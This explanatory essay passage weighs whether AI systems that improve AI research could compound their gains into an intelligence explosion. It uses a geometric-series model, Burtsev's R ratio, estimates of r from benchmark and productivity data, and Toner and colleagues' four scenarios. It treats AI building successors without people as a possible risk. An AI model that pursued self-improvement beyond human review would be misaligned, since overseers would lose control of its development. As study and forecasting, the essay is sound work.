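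Self-improving agents may need less checking. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes ELITE, a system that reads the code of several rewritten agents and combines their best features without running each one on test tasks. ELITE raised a coding agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took almost nine times as long. The developers still needed ordinary tests to measure the final agent's performance.

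These percentages do not apply to agents that train models, because they have to train a changed model before testing it. Checking a change then depends largely on having enough compute. Predictions like LM2LM's can replace many of the training runs, but not all.

### When gains compound

Suppose a first improvement makes research 10% more productive, and the extra productivity leads to a second improvement of 5%, then one of 2.5%, and so on. Each gain is half the one before. If *g* is the first gain and *r* is the ratio between each gain and the last, the total is

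*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … = *g*/(1 − *r*)

If the first round produces a gain of *g* = 10% and each later gain is *r* = 0.5 times the one before, the gains add up to a total that approaches 20%. (If the gains multiply instead, the total approaches about 21%.) With *r* = 0.9, the sum approaches 100%. When *r* is 1, every round adds another 10% and the total grows without limit. When *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

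It is hard to tell from the first few rounds which case applies. With *r* = 0.9 the first three gains are 10%, 9% and 8.1%, and with *r* = 1.1 they are 10%, 11% and 12.1%. Telling these apart requires measuring each gain to within about a percentage point. When Qwen3.8-27B edited its own weights for five generations, the ratio between one gain and the next varied between 0 and 7, too widely to give a useful estimate of *r*.

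Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks a similar ratio into three parts:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much a better AI system could raise the productivity of further research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder (unrelated to substitution). Gains grow from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

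Suppose one step of progress could make research 20% more productive (*a* = 0.20), but only 60% of the benefit gets through (χ = 0.6) because people can't review all the results and there aren't enough chips to test every idea. If each step also makes the next one 15% harder, *R* is 0.6 × 0.20/0.15 = 0.8, and the gains fade. If the company clears the backlog so that 90% gets through, *R* rises to 1.2 and the gains compound, even though the model is no more capable than before. More capable agents raise *a*, while slow human review and fixed compute lower χ.

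Harder problems raise σ, and some kinds of progress have a fixed limit. If a chip's low-level code already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, agents can at most double the code's speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which agents rapidly improve one part of AI development until the parts they can't improve limit overall progress.

Burtsev also shows why fast progress is weak evidence of compounding. In his basic model, adding staff or chips can speed up progress without changing *R*. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with *R* below 1, even if AI caused most of the speedup. *R* can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, because each cycle takes time. If a cycle lasts six months and *R* is 1.2, the extra gain can grow by at most 20% every six months.

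Measuring one company at a time could also miss compounding across the industry. Suppose there are two companies, and a gain at either one leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Without the other, each company's gains would shrink with every round. But if both improve by 10%, each then improves by another 11% (7% from its own gain and 4% from the other's), so each round of gains is 1.1 times as large as the last.

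### What the ratio might be now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used at Anthropic. Their reasoning follows an improvement around the loop:

1. Researchers make training 1% more efficient, which has much the same effect as 1% more computing power.
2. On past trends, this raises a model's index score by about 0.065 points.
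3. The better model makes research more productive. If a whole point is worth 15%, then 0.065 points is worth 1%.
4. The extra 1% of research effort eventually makes training another 1% more efficient.

The second gain is then as large as the first, so *r* is 1. Progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each point on the index raised research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, Anthropic's research productivity would have had to rise by more than about 15% when it switched to Opus 4.8.

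For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's best public model was then 16 points below Opus 4.8. If staff have since become four times as productive, as they estimated with Claude Mythos Preview, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. That gives an *r* of about 0.6, so a 1% gain in efficiency would eventually grow to about 2.4%.

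Small changes to the assumptions change *r* a lot. The fourfold figure is very likely too high. With Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 times, each point adds less than 3% and *r* falls to about 0.2. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones did. The fourth step is uncertain too, because it assumes that 1% more effort brings 1% more efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of 1.2% to 1.9% for three fields of AI research. Those estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but at 1.9%, even the original 9% would put *r* slightly above 1.

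The available numbers therefore don't show which side of the threshold AI development is on, although Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that it is still below. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and compute. The two staff members who wrote the note find none of the evidence for these reasons overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

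Experiments on individual systems don't settle whether gains compound either. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, some systems have become better at producing later improvements in limited settings, but none has shown reliable acceleration. Pu and colleagues recommend running the old and new improvement procedures from the same starting system with equal budgets, and reporting the total cost separately. Otherwise, slightly larger gains from a method that spends ten times as much could look like compounding.

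### Arguments about acceleration

Anthropic argues that progress could keep accelerating even if AI agents lack good research judgment, because most progress is incremental. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart, and the company estimates that setting research directions is less than 10% of the work.

The argument that agents can accelerate research without research judgment is a good one for a large speedup, but not by itself for a compounding one. If people do 5% of the work and agents do the rest instantly, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 20 times. For a larger speedup, agents must take over some of that 5%, which requires research judgment. Anthropic also argues, less cautiously, that Claude's judgment is improving. The company says that progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments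 researchers can run. That makes incremental research easier to automate, but it also makes compute more important. Anthropic expects compute to largely determine the pace of progress if AI systems ever build their successors without people.

Anthropic says progress could stall, for example if chip production or electricity is limited, or if more data and compute do not produce good judgment. It considers this unlikely because none of its capability measures has levelled off. But capability can keep rising steadily while *r* is below 1, as long as the company keeps adding chips and staff.

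Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly AI transforms society will be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. They regard advanced AI as transformative and include the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the questions that need better evidence. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet.

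Their claim is mainly about what happens outside AI companies, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's. A company could double the speed of its research while hospitals and courts take years to adopt the results. Organisational limits are probably easier to remove inside a company, because the staff know the tools well and can change their own procedures. But these limits still exist at Anthropic, where employees now produce more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

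The experts at the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe agreed on more than their forecasts suggest. They broadly accepted that an extreme acceleration is possible and worth preparing for now, and that outsiders need better information from AI companies. Those with strong views about what would happen fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expecting slower progress that levels off earlier. Toner and colleagues describe four ways the process could go:

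- In an explosion, AI takes over more and more of the research, and its growing speed overcomes each obstacle in turn.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the research yields too little to keep the gains going.
- Under Amdahl's law, AI speeds up some tasks while others, such as devising new research programmes, still hold back the whole.
- In an expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

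The explosion requires *r* to stay above 1 for a long time, while in a fizzle *r* falls below 1 even when little human work is left. In the other two cases, the outcome depends on whether agents can learn the remaining tasks faster than those tasks become the bottleneck.

Participants also disagreed about whether AI that can do AI research would be equally good at other things. It might need large amounts of new data for each field, or have to wait for slow experiments in the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration could at first be limited to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

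Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will quickly resolve the main disagreement, because both groups can explain away results they did not expect. For instance, models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard when the workshop met. One side could attribute this to a basic lack of intelligence, and the other to a lack of good software, which developers would soon fix. Similarly, rapid automation of coding could be a step towards automating everything else, or it could mean only that coding is unusually easy to specify and check.

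If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as agents learn the old ones, that would be evidence for the expanding pie. Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how companies divide their computing between experiments designed mainly by people and those designed mainly by AI. If a company gave more of its scarce chips to experiments designed by AI, that would suggest its leaders trust the agents' judgment.
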